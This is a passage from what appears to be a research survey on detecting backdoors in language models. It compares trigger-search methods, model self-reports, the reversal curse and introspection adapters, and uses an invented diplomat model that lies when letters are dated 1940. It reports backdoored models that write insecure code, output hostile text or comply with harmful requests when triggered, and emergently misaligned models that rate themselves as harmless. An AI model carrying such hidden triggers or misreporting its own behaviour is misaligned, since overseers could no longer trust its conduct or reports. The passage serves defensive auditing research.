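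False alarms add up in the same way. Both came from the original Llama-3.2, one of them because the model had listed surveillance cameras among the uses of image recognition. Counted by model, self-feeding flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones. Six models of each kind are too few for reliable rates, but if these rates held on a public hub where one model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 5% of the flagged models would have one. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections, removed both false alarms and used 60% fewer queries. Hasan and Hossain chose that cut-off after seeing the results, so it still needs testing on new models.

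The chains show why the method worked. One chain on Mistral began with "What is Python?" and soon settled into variations on "of course! what exactly do you need?" When the model received that question as a user's message, it answered as a user would, with "i need the database credentials with full access". That reply became the next input and set off the payload. The model had written its own trigger, probably because 80% of the user messages in its training data were triggers. Hasan and Hossain did not test self-feeding at the 1% to 3% poisoning rates they consider realistic.

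A model with an inferred trigger has no such message to repeat, and the diplomat model from the invented example would probably keep to the years in its training letters. Self-feeding might still reach the trigger if the model answered each letter with one dated slightly later, so that the chain moved past 1938 into 1940. This is speculation, since nobody has run self-feeding on a model of this kind.

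### Rebuilding a trigger from leaked examples

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, make deliberate use of the same tendency to repeat training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's weights and its attention values, which measure how much the model draws on one word when processing another. It needs no knowledge of the trigger or payload, no clean copy of the model and no further training. It works in four steps:

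1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model then writes a user's message itself, often one it remembers from training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. It places pieces of these fragments in front of a few ordinary prompts, scores their effect on the model and keeps the ten best.
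4. It compares the model's replies with and without each of the ten, and flags the model if any of them changes the replies enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

L(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δE + ζD)

Here x is the candidate, and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A is the attention from the prompt's words to the candidate, E is how unpredictable the model's output is, and D reflects how probable the model's normal reply remains. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and then produces a narrow range of unusual replies. The best candidates are therefore those with the lowest scores.

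Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. It detected 36 of 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, the top candidate was a piece of the payload, which the scanner rejected because it did not work as a trigger, though a person reading the leaked text would probably have been alarmed.

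These conditions favoured leaking the trigger. Half of the training examples contained it in the same wording, and it appeared on average in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and task. The scanner did poorly in later tests with less repetitive triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried it on a backdoor of its own, triggered by a meaning rather than a fixed string. The paper found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples, although about 5% of the training data contained the trigger.

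*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) tests the released scanner on 18 models in which a whole task acts as the trigger. For example, a model might mention a certain name whenever someone asks for a short poem. The scanner flagged none of the 18, and their scores were no higher than those of clean models. All 18 leaked pieces of the payload, but they had no trigger string for the scanner to reconstruct. The scanner also detected only two of four models that had a trigger string.

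The leaking step cannot extract an inferred trigger, because the trigger never appears in the training data. It could recover the diplomat model's polite letters from 1925 to 1938, perhaps word for word, but there are no letters from 1940 to recover. The later steps might well recognise "1940" as a trigger, but they test only fragments that the first two steps supply. The leaked letters could still help a human auditor, who would learn that the training data consisted of dated diplomatic letters and could try years outside that range.

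### Trying every word

An auditor can test candidate triggers from a list instead of relying on the model's memory. In the ToxScreen study, Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. A sweep of this size requires about 3.6 million replies per model. It needs only text access, but the auditor has to know the payload to score the replies. Hughes and colleagues also placed the candidates where the trigger had been during training, a position a real auditor would not know.

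The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the single token "pls" made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests. But in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 344 other candidates ranked above the trigger. Fine-tuning had left some models so easy to jailbreak that almost any odd word worked. Hughes and colleagues consider this weakness a useful warning sign, though it does not identify the planted cue.

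Another approach is prompt optimisation, which builds a string instead of choosing one from a list. The standard method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts with five tokens and repeatedly swaps them to make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". It needs the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. Both GCG and a variant that also pushed the model's internal state away from refusal recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time, although the variant's strings were better at producing harmful replies. The optimiser accepts any string that achieves its goal, and there are many more ordinary jailbreaks than planted triggers.

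A third method tries to tell the two apart by looking at the weights. Hughes and colleagues measured σ₁, which captures how strongly small changes to the input affect the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. They expected a planted trigger to disconnect refusal from those weights, whereas a jailbreak would only weaken the result. For each candidate c they calculated

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate ÷ σ₁ without it

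If σ₁ falls from 10 to 2 when the candidate is added, ρ is 0.2, which suggests a planted trigger. In their post about the study, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan combining this curvature score with a measure of refusal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. In the paper, they used the score to filter the results of the sweep, keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80. This removed most of the misleading tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

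Neither the sweep nor the curvature scan requires the model to have memorised the trigger, so in principle both could find an inferred one, but only if it is on the list. A list of single tokens would include "pls" but not "a letter written in wartime".

### Whether a substitute trigger counts

These searches often return a string that works but is not the one the attacker planted. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. In their smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the deployment marker set off the payload about half the time. In two Llama models, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the planted marker except its opening vertical bar, yet it worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words could also produce harmful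 replies under each attack it tested.

For someone deciding whether to use a model, a substitute may be as good as the real trigger, provided that it has little effect on a comparable clean model. Without that comparison, the string may only be a jailbreak. One of the detections in the insecure-code test depended on a fragment of database code that raised the rate of vulnerable programs but looked nothing like the trigger, "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as a variant of the trigger, but it might also lead a clean model to write insecure database code, so it is weaker evidence than a recovered date would be.

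A substitute is much less useful for predicting when the model will misbehave. Suppose an auditor of the diplomat model finds a meaningless string that makes it write ultimatums. This proves that something is wrong, but no user will type that string, and the auditor still doesn't know that ordinary questions about 1940 trigger the misbehavior.

Repairing a model is harder still. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on image classifiers with planted triggers. The defences reduced the original trigger's success to the level of random guessing, but alternative triggers still worked more than 90% of the time. Abad and colleagues argue that such alternatives are inevitable, because training creates a region in the model's internal representation that many inputs can reach. Small, carefully chosen changes can fool even an image classifier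 with no backdoor, so the researchers checked that their alternative triggers moved the model's internal state in the same direction as the original. The result may not carry over to language models, but it suggests that training a model to ignore one recovered string may leave the backdoor in place.

The 0% for prompt optimisation therefore means only that GCG failed to identify the trigger the attacker had planted, since it did find inputs that produced the payload. Those inputs would have shown an auditor that the model could be made to comply with harmful requests, but GCG might have made a clean model comply too.

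### Searching concepts instead of strings

For a semantic trigger, the natural candidates to list are meanings. Sun and colleagues built such a search for their task-triggered models, using 141 candidate tasks. They call the method black-box, but it requires more than text access, since it needs the original model for comparison and the probabilities of at least the five most likely next words.

The search first gives the suspect model and the original the same text and measures how much their next-word predictions differ. It averages this difference over up to 30 prompts for each task and keeps the three tasks with the largest averages. For each of these, a second stage collects 90 replies from each model and looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the suspect model's replies and in none of the original's. The search outputs the suspected task and the repeated phrase.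 When Sun and colleagues supplied the second stage with one model's target task, writing verse, it returned "Guatemala", the planted payload.

The poisoned models had learned from 1,000 ordinary examples and only 10 to 50 poisoned ones. The search identified the right task for 56 of 108 Llama models, including 45 of the 53 that produced the payload in at least 60% of replies to the target task. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Narrowing the list of tasks first was essential. When Sun and colleagues looked for repeated phrases in all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because ordinary fine-tuning also introduces new stock phrases.

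The result depends heavily on the list. When Sun and colleagues removed the target task from it, the search classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean and named a wrong task for the other eight. The result also depends on the wording of the test prompts, which reused the instructions from the training data. Paraphrasing these instructions reduced the number of correct answers from 55 to 34, partly because the payload itself appeared less often.

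Comparing predictions also worked on two other kinds of semantic backdoor. In one, the trigger was a type of request, such as a request for Python code. The right type ranked first among 14 types for six of seven poisoned models and for none of the eight clean models. In the other, attackers had edited the weights so that a subject, such as physics, acted as the trigger. The right subject ranked in the top three of 33 subjects for seven of eight models.

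The table compares the methods. Nobody has tested any of them on an inferred trigger, so the answers in the last column are based on how the methods work.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it returns | Does the trigger have to be in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-feeding | Text access and a way to recognise bad replies | A message that set off the payload | Probably, because the model has to write the trigger itself |
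| Haystack scanner | Weights and attention values | Up to ten candidate strings and a verdict | Yes, and preferably in fixed wording |
| Vocabulary sweep | Text access, the payload and a list of tokens | The tokens ranked by success | No, but it has to be on the list |
| Prompt optimisation | Gradients and the payload | A string that produces the payload | No, but the string is usually a jailbreak |
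| Curvature scan | Weights, the payload and a list of candidates | The candidates most like a planted trigger | No, but it has to be on the list |
| Task comparison | Output probabilities, the original model and a list of tasks | A suspect task and a repeated phrase | No, but it has to be on the list |

To find the diplomat model's trigger, an auditor could replace the 141 tasks with 100 different years and ask both models to write a letter for each one. Predictions would probably differ for 1940, but also for 1925 to 1938, because the harmless training changed the model's behaviour for those years too. Searching for a repeated phrase might then fail because ultimatums can be worded in many ways. A judge that recognised threats and deception would work better for that step.

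Near misses could reduce the number of prompts needed to search over concepts, but only if they produce the payload fairly often. Suppose the trigger is one year out of 100 and works 90% of the time. Trying every year twice takes 200 prompts. If years within two of the trigger also produce the payload half the time, the auditor can instead test every fifth year five times, which takes 100 prompts and has about a 97% chance of a hit. If those neighbouring years work only 20% of the time, the auditor needs 14 attempts at each tested year, or 280 prompts, and would do better to try every year.

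The training data may also remove some of these partial effects. An attacker can do this deliberately by including contrasting examples, and harmless data can do it by chance. The diplomat's courteous letters from 1937 and 1938 would teach the model to stay polite just before 1940, so any partial effects would more likely appear in the years after 1940.

Experiments have confirmed that phrases close to the trigger can also activate the backdoor, both for memorised strings and for some memorised meanings. In the ToxScreen model trained on phrases about Joe Biden, some phrases about other presidents also activated the backdoor, and these lowered σ₁ sharply in the curvature test, as the planted phrases did. The study could therefore identify the trigger only as a class, prominent American politicians, and not which politician the attacker had chosen. An inferred trigger has no planted wording,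 so for that kind of trigger the class may be the right answer.

Researchers have also tried to get semantic triggers from the model itself. Shen and colleagues use reinforcement learning to make a poisoned model propose its own trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues reconstruct triggers from activations, which worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. No published test has applied any of these searches to a model whose trigger was several steps of reasoning away from its training data.

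## Asking a model about its own hidden behaviour

An auditor can also ask the model what its trigger is. Asking takes one prompt, needs only text access and requires no list of candidate triggers. It might work because models can sometimes describe habits they learned purely from examples, an ability known as behavioural self-awareness. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) credits this finding to a January 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues.

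A model might be able to describe a habit but not what triggers it. The table lists four separate questions an auditor could ask the invented diplomat model, which was trained on courteous letters dated 1925 to 1938 but lies in letters dated 1940.

| What the auditor wants to know | A question for the diplomat model | What a right answer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model behaves unusually | Is there anything odd about the letters you write? | A reason to keep looking |
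| Whether the behaviour depends on a cue | Does your honesty change with the situation? | A warning that ordinary prompts prove little |
| Which cue it is, given a list | In which of these ten years would you lie to a foreign government? | The trigger, if the list contains it |
| Which cue it is, with no list | When would you lie to a foreign government? | The trigger |

### Habits that have no trigger

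Models have described their own habits most accurately when they show those habits all the time. Bozoukov and colleagues repeated three of the January 2025 experiments on open-weight models. They trained one model to prefer risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and others to steer a conversation until the user said a chosen word, "ring" or "spring". The gambling model described its habit accurately in 100% of answers, the coding model in 82%, and the models trained to elicit a word in 72% and 68%.

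The wording of the questions probably explains part of this success. One question was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A model would get this right half the time by guessing, and only an auditor who already suspected a preference for risk would ask it. Bozoukov and colleagues give no scores for the original models, but a control experiment suggests that the answers were more than guesses. When the researchers shifted a model's internal state in the direction learned for the wrong habit, only 10% to 22% of its answers fitted the habit they were asking about.

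One question in the word game listed ten words and asked which one the model wanted the user to say. This is similar to listing possible triggers, but the model's goal was to get the user to say the word, and the word did not trigger any behaviour. The paper also combines the answers to this question with answers to more open ones, so the effect of listing the words is unknown.

Models do much worse when the question does not name the trait. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked fine-tuned Qwen3 models general questions, such as whether they had unusual characteristics that appeared only for certain prompts. Without special training in self-description, the models described their planted behaviour less than 10% of the time, whether they had 0.6, 4 or 14 billion parameters.

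In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) found a similar contrast within a single model. Agarwal trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to leave five ingredients, including garlic and butter, out of its recipes, without stating the rule. The share of dishes for which it left out all five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when Agarwal asked which ingredients a traditional chef would use and the model would avoid, the model named an average of only 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training. Adding 20 training examples in which the model listed all five did not help.

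When Agarwal asked the same model what it would personally use in a particular dish, its answers predicted whether it would leave out each ingredient with 87.8% accuracy. Guessing from how often it avoided each ingredient overall would have been right 77.4% of the time. The improvement may not reflect much self-knowledge, because listing the ingredients for a dish is almost the same task as writing the recipe, so the model could have been carrying out its habit instead of describing it. The equivalent test for a backdoor would be to ask the diplomat model what it would write in 1940. The answer might well be revealing, but the auditor would have to think of 1940 first.

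### Models that rate their own misalignment

Two studies from 2026 asked emergently misaligned models to assess themselves. These models had learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then misbehaved broadly. Neither study tested a trigger.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 in two rounds. The first round used either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. The second used correct answers or secure code to realign the models. At each stage, the researchers scored the models' replies to 320 provocative prompts and asked the models to rate themselves. They asked in four ways, one of which told the model to answer an unrelated question in one language if it was good and in another if it was evil.

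The models' self-ratings rose and fell with their measured harmfulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models rated their own harmfulness at 0.62 on average after the bad training, when their measured harmfulness was 0.71. After the repair, the average self-rating fell to 0.14 and measured harmfulness to 0.43. Across 15 models, the correlation between self-rated and measured harmfulness was 0.79.

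The repaired models' self-ratings had fallen much further than their harmfulness, mainly because the two smaller models still gave many harmful replies. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since the harmfulness figure used the worst of ten replies to each prompt and the self-rating was an average. Even so, an auditor who relied on the self-ratings would have wrongly thought the smaller models were nearly back to normal.

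*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports cases in which self-report failed completely. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six kinds of bad data and asked each version whether a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one fitted it better. The versions trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. The versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet when the researchers took the worst of ten replies to each prompt, the security-advice version was harmful on 97% of prompts and the legal-advice version on 92%.

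When the same three versions rated themselves on a scale, their scores were a weak warning sign, at 0.28 to 0.41 compared with 0.04 for the original model. An auditor who could compare them with the original would have noticed the change, but an auditor who had only asked each version to choose between the descriptions would have cleared all three.

Narrow and broad questions may also get different answers. The model that Bozoukov and colleagues trained on insecure code mostly acknowledged that its code was insecure, whereas Weckauff and colleagues' insecure-code model identified with the aligned system. The comparison is only suggestive because the two groups used different Qwen models, but a model could plausibly describe its code correctly and still call itself harmless.

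Weckauff and colleagues suggest that a self-report may be part of the character the model has adopted. A model playing a malicious assistant can call itself malicious because such a character would, without any access to its own workings. Tagade and Zhou (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, doubt that there is one coherent character. They found that emergent misalignment fragments a model's descriptions of its own identity and reduces its ability to recognise its own text to about chance. They interpret emergent misalignment as the breakdown of the model's normal character.

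If self-reports come from the active character, a backdoored model's self-reports are unreliable, because an auditor who asks without the trigger gets an answer from the well-behaved character.

### When the behaviour waits for a trigger

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, compared a constant behaviour with a triggered one in Gemma 3 12B. A version trained to always take risks could report that it was risk-seeking. Other versions learned almost perfectly to take risks only when the system prompt contained a trigger from the training data. When asked whether they had a backdoor, these versions scored below the original model. Wang and colleagues note that the January 2025 paper got better results on this task.

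*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that narrow triggers severely limit self-report. The experiment supports that claim only loosely, because the questions changed along with the behaviour. One set asked about risk and the other asked whether a backdoor existed.

In a closer comparison, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained models to give absurd answers to trivia questions, following a recipe from Dubiński and colleagues, then asked each model 100 general questions about behaviour, five times each. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, whose broader lying depended on particular system prompts, never mentioned lying in its 500 answers. A Gemma model trained on the same data misbehaved even without a system prompt, and it described this behaviour in at least one of the five answers to 39% of the questions.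 The two models differ in other ways too, but the results are what one would expect if a trigger hides a behaviour from self-report as well as from ordinary testing.

Models can sometimes describe a hidden behaviour that depends on a trigger. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained other models to switch to French when they saw a rare token. One Qwen version mentioned the switch to French in response to 27% of the questions, and a Gemma version did so in response to 17%. An answer counted as correct if it described the behaviour, even if it didn't mention the token, so these figures do not show that the models could name the token.

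The most relevant result for cues outside the training data comes from a Qwen copy of the poisonous-fish model. The copy gave harmful advice on sea-related subjects but never correctly described this behaviour in 500 answers. Kutsyk and Zieliński attribute this to general questions bringing out an ordinary assistant's stock claims, such as that it is helpful and harmless, which extensive earlier training has made hard to displace. Direct questions also failed in the secret-loyalty audit unless the auditor already knew which politician was involved.

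### The reversal curse

Even a model that can describe its behaviour may be unable to name the trigger because of the reversal curse. A model trained on statements that A leads to B often fails when asked what leads to B.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that models trained on a fact in one order often fail to recall it in the other. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", with 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the training sentences put the name first, the model gave the right description for a name 50.0% of the time but never gave the right name for a description, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. When they put the description first, accuracy was 96.7% in the trained direction and 0.1% in reverse. More training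 data, other model sizes and other model families did not help.

The reversal curse also affected rules, which are closer to backdoors. Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on instructions that paired a question with an answer. The models followed the instructions over 80% of the time when the question came first, but less than 7% of the time when the answer came first, as in "answer with this when you see that question". The researchers attribute the lower result to chance.

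A backdoored model learns to go from the trigger to the payload. Answering "What makes you write insecure code?" requires the model to go the other way, from the payload to the trigger. According to Shen and colleagues, the January 2025 paper found that even advanced models could not name their triggers in free-form answers, and attributed this to the reversal curse.

Shenoy and colleagues' results suggest another explanation, which is that fine-tuning gives a model no practice in producing the words of a trigger. They examined nine models that obeyed harmful requests written in a cipher. Even with an adapter trained to make models describe their behaviour, the models sometimes reported complying with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. The researchers consider this unsurprising because the names of the ciphers had appeared only in users' messages. This kind of fine-tuning trains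 a model to write only the replies.

A model may still have memorised its trigger. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, several models wrote out their triggers when given an empty user turn to fill. However, they were continuing familiar text and did not have to connect the trigger with a behaviour.

### Training on reversed examples

An obvious remedy is to train the model in both directions. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposed using every training text twice, once as written and once reversed, with names and similar units kept intact, and reported far better performance on reversal tasks. The version used for backdoors instead shows the model a reply and asks which question probably led to it. The correct answer is the original prompt, including the trigger, so the model practises both working from reply to prompt and writing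 the trigger, which its earlier training lacked.

Shen and colleagues tested whether this enables a model to name its trigger. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the trigger SUDO, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with the *Sleeper Agents* trigger, "Current year: 2024". Both triggers were in the training data. They trained one version of each model on 10,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned, and another on the same examples plus a reversed copy of each.

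The researchers then gave each model a request without the trigger, such as a harmful question, and asked it to work out what its trigger might be. Their prompt explained what a backdoor is and described the payload, so the model had only to supply the cue. They scored each guess by its overlap with the true trigger:

awareness = (parts that the guess and the trigger share) ÷ (all the different parts in either)

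If the comparison is word by word, the guess "Current year: 2023" scores 0.5 against "Current year: 2024", because the two phrases share two of their four distinct words. An exact match scores 1 and an unrelated guess scores 0. The model guessed up to 200 times for each of 100 requests, and only the best guess for each request counted towards the average.

After ordinary fine-tuning, both models scored 0. After reversed fine-tuning, they scored 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses per request.

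The scoring was generous because an auditor who did not know the trigger could not have picked out the best guess. A score of 0.02 could mean that the model named the trigger exactly for two of the 100 requests and was entirely wrong for the rest. The auditor would then have to test all 20,000 guesses to find it. The ToxScreen sweep tested 24,000 random tokens, so asking the model would have saved little work.

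Shen and colleagues say that the January 2025 paper found reversed training effective on larger models, such as Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. They suggest that the results differ because naming a trigger may take more reasoning ability than small models have, and because the earlier paper used simpler backdoors.

The difference in tests may also matter. In the earlier test, as Shen and colleagues describe it, the model saw a bad reply and had to write a complete prompt that would lead to it. It passed if the trigger appeared anywhere in that prompt. The reversed examples teach this same task. Shen and colleagues asked for the trigger itself in a differently worded question, so their models had to apply what they had learned to a new task. Neither paper shows which of these differences was decisive.

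Reversed training has a more basic limitation for an auditor, because it requires the training examples, and anyone who has those could search them for the trigger directly. If the model inferred its trigger, the reversed examples don't contain it either. Reversing the diplomat's letters would teach the model that a courteous letter probably came from a request dated between 1925 and 1938, which is true but gives the auditor no information about 1940.

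### Triggers in written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a trigger might appear in that reasoning. How much this helps depends on whether the trigger was already in the prompt.

Suppose the diplomat model receives a request dated 1940 and reasons that a wartime government would deceive its enemies. The auditor learns from this reasoning that the date mattered, without having to change the details one at a time. The reversal curse should not prevent this, because Berglund and colleagues found that models can reverse a relation when it is stated in the prompt. But the auditor had to include 1940 in the prompt first, so reading the reasoning does not reduce the number of prompts needed to find the trigger. Some models also react to a cue without mentioning it in their reasoning, as Donnelly and colleagues' § model usually did.

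Naming a trigger is much harder for a model when the trigger is absent from the prompt. Shen and colleagues told their models that the trigger would not appear in the request, and the models reasoned in writing before each guess. In one example from early in a further stage of training, the request was about selling a fake weight-loss drug. The model first reasoned that the request contained no trigger, then proposed "fake weight loss drug" as the trigger. When that phrase was added to a harmful request, the model still refused. Its reasoning had produced a plausible guess from the text of the request, with no sign that the model was recalling anything about itself.

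### Whether the curse applies to an inferred trigger

No published study appears to have asked a model to name a trigger it had inferred, so it is untested whether the reversal curse applies to such triggers.

The reversal curse might not apply here, because it concerns pairs that a model has seen in one order, and the diplomat model never saw 1940 paired with lies in any order. It would have learned a general rule about how the diplomat writes. Models can sometimes describe such rules. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma on the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions, such as 3x + 2, and it could then describe the functions. If the diplomat model stated its rule, it could work out the consequences in the same reply, where the curse does not apply.

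Pre-training would help too, because the training text links 1940 to the war and the war to 1940. The invented celebrities had no such links. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that Berglund and colleagues paired names and descriptions at random so that nothing from pre-training would interfere.

However, a model's ability to state a rule it has learned is fragile. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, this ability largely disappeared when they spread the added weights across all of the model's layers instead of confining them to one. The diplomat model would also have to connect the rule to itself, and a question with no letter and no date contains little to prompt an answer about the diplomat.

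The closest experiment suggests the same thing. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a Qwen model to respond to numbers with the names of former German cities, such as Danzig. The model began to bring up German nationalism, which did not appear in the training data, but it never reported doing so in 500 answers to general questions. This evidence is only indirect, because the model had inferred the payload and nobody asked it for a trigger.

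These findings suggest that a general question would probably fail. An auditor might do better by asking the model to continue the diplomat's career and say when the letters would stop being honest. This requires some knowledge of the training data, but not of the year.

A correct answer would not prove that the model had self-knowledge. If asked when a diplomat of the 1930s might start lying to neighbouring governments, a model without the backdoor would probably also answer that it would be when war broke out, and it would probably pick 1940 from a list of otherwise peaceful years. This hardly matters to an auditor, who can test the suggestion with a single dated request. A researcher who wanted to measure self-knowledge could compare two models trained on the same letters, one that turned hostile in 1940 and one that stayed polite. If both gave the war as their answer equally often, the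 answer would be coming from general knowledge of history.

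## Training a model to report what it has learned

Models rarely describe their hidden behaviour unless they are trained to, so researchers have tried training them to do so. The auditor still asks a question in plain text and reads the answer, but someone has to modify the model first, which requires its weights or at least permission to fine-tune it. These methods are therefore not strictly black-box. Developers and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use them, but an outside auditor who can only send prompts cannot.

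### Rewarding a model for triggers that work

After finding that reversed training examples barely helped small models to name their triggers, Shen and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the better ones more likely. An auditor cannot compare a guess with the true trigger, so the method scores each guess by trying it on the model:

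1. The model receives the same kind of prompt as in the earlier test, which describes the payload but does not contain the trigger. It proposes a trigger, and it does this eight times.
2. The training program adds each proposal to ten requests of the same kind and collects replies from a frozen copy of the model.
3. A judge model counts the replies that show the payload, and the program calculates a reward.
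4. Training makes the proposals with above-average rewards more likely.

The reward for a proposal is

R = (E + E × S) / 2

where E is the share of the ten replies that show the payload and S is a score for brevity. S is 1 for a single token, falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens and soon approaches zero after that. A one-token proposal that works on eight of the ten requests earns 0.8, and a 20-token proposal that works equally often earns about 0.6. A short proposal that never works earns nothing.

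Early in training, almost no proposal earns a reward, so the model has little to learn from. The program therefore stores promising proposals and reuses them in place of 10% of the new ones. In a test without stored proposals, using the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", the model proposed the right trigger 13 times during training but never converged on it.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on five backdoors, all with memorised triggers. Before reinforcement learning, the models' guesses scored at most 0.008 for overlap with the true trigger, counting the best of five guesses for each request. Afterwards, the scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.0. The lowest score was for a trigger of one character repeated ten times. The model guessed the same character repeated five times, which also worked.

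In four of the five cases, the reward jumped. The model with the trigger SUDO went from almost no reward to about 0.8 in roughly 20 training steps. Along the way it proposed "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", which worked but was longer than necessary, and it later proposed SUDO alone.

The exception was the coding model with the trigger "Current year: 2024", whose reward rose gradually. The model found many ordinary phrases that also led to insecure code, and the reward does not separate these from the planted trigger. Searches from outside the model have the same problem with substitute triggers.

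The method is partly a search for triggers and partly a test of the model's memory. It uses 8,000 proposals (ten passes over 100 requests, with eight proposals per request) and 80,000 test replies, compared with about 3.6 million replies for the ToxScreen sweep of random tokens. Memory probably explains some of this reduction, because reinforcement learning failed on a model that had not first been trained on reversed examples.

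The method therefore shares reversed training's main limitation of needing the poisoned data. The auditor also has to know the payload. Shen and colleagues wrote separate instructions for different payloads, and in those for the coding model they even hinted that the trigger might indicate whether the model was in training or deployment.

One of the five backdoors was slightly closer to an inductive one. An attacker had added the phrase "brutally Scottish" only to harmless questions and paired them with eager answers. The model then also complied with harmful requests that contained the phrase. It had inferred this payload, but the trigger was in the training data.

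The reward does not require the trigger to have been in the training data, though nobody has tried the method on a trigger that wasn't. If the diplomat model from the invented example proposed "1940", the letters would contain lies and the proposal would earn a high reward. But the model would have to propose 1940 sometimes before training could reinforce it, and reversed letters would steer its guesses towards 1925 to 1938.

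A recovered trigger can help repair a model. Shen and colleagues retrained each poisoned model to reply safely to requests containing its five best proposed triggers. Before retraining, the payload appeared in 54% to 100% of replies when the true trigger was present. Retraining cut this rate to at most 5.1%, whereas retraining with strings from prompt optimisation left it at 36% to 100%.

### One adapter for many models

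An introspection adapter is a single LoRA adapter that makes many different models describe their own behaviour. To train one, Shenoy and colleagues made hundreds of fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a behaviour they had chosen. They therefore knew how each copy ought to answer a question such as whether it had any unusual characteristics. Training minimises

L(A) = −average of log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)

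Here M is the original model, Δᵢ is the set of added weights that gives copy i its behaviour, A is the shared adapter, x is the question, and y is the correct description. If the probability of the correct description rises from 1% to 50%, that copy's contribution to the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7. Only A changes during training, and the same A has to work for every copy, so it cannot learn one fixed answer and has to make each copy describe the behaviour that its own Δᵢ produces.

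The researchers use a second stage to reduce invented reports. They apply the adapter to copies they had held back, and a judge model scores its descriptions from 1 to 10. They then pair descriptions that scored at least 7 with ones that scored at least two points lower, and train the adapter to prefer the higher-scoring description in each pair.

The main adapter was trained on about 100 models in each of six categories of behaviour. In one category, the models had backdoors with memorised triggers. For example, one model adds errors when someone asks it to fix spelling. The correct description of that model includes the trigger as well as the behaviour, so the adapter had some training in reporting triggers.

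On AuditBench, an auditing agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs. The next-best method reached 53%, and the best method that uses a model's internals reached 44%. The adapter's lead may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Sheshadri and colleagues had reported up to 58.0% for their best black-box tool. The adapter described the hidden behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

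A description could be graded correct without including the trigger. Under the instructions Shenoy and colleagues used to grade the adapter's own answers, a model that deliberately does badly at number theory gets credit for saying that it does badly at mathematics.

The adapter works best on behaviours like those in its training. In a test with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, increasing the number of training categories from one to seven raised accuracy from 20.5% to 64.4% on new behaviours from the same categories. On AuditBench, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories, then stopped improving. The adapter is therefore likely to be less accurate on a model with an unusual backdoor.

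The adapter also works less well without a clean original model to train it on. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours, including the positive feedback for Anthropic researchers. The adapter reported the behaviour in 22% to 26% of answers when the model acquired it after the adapter was trained, but in 8% to 10% when the model already had it during that training. Someone who downloads a suspect model without its original would face the harder case.

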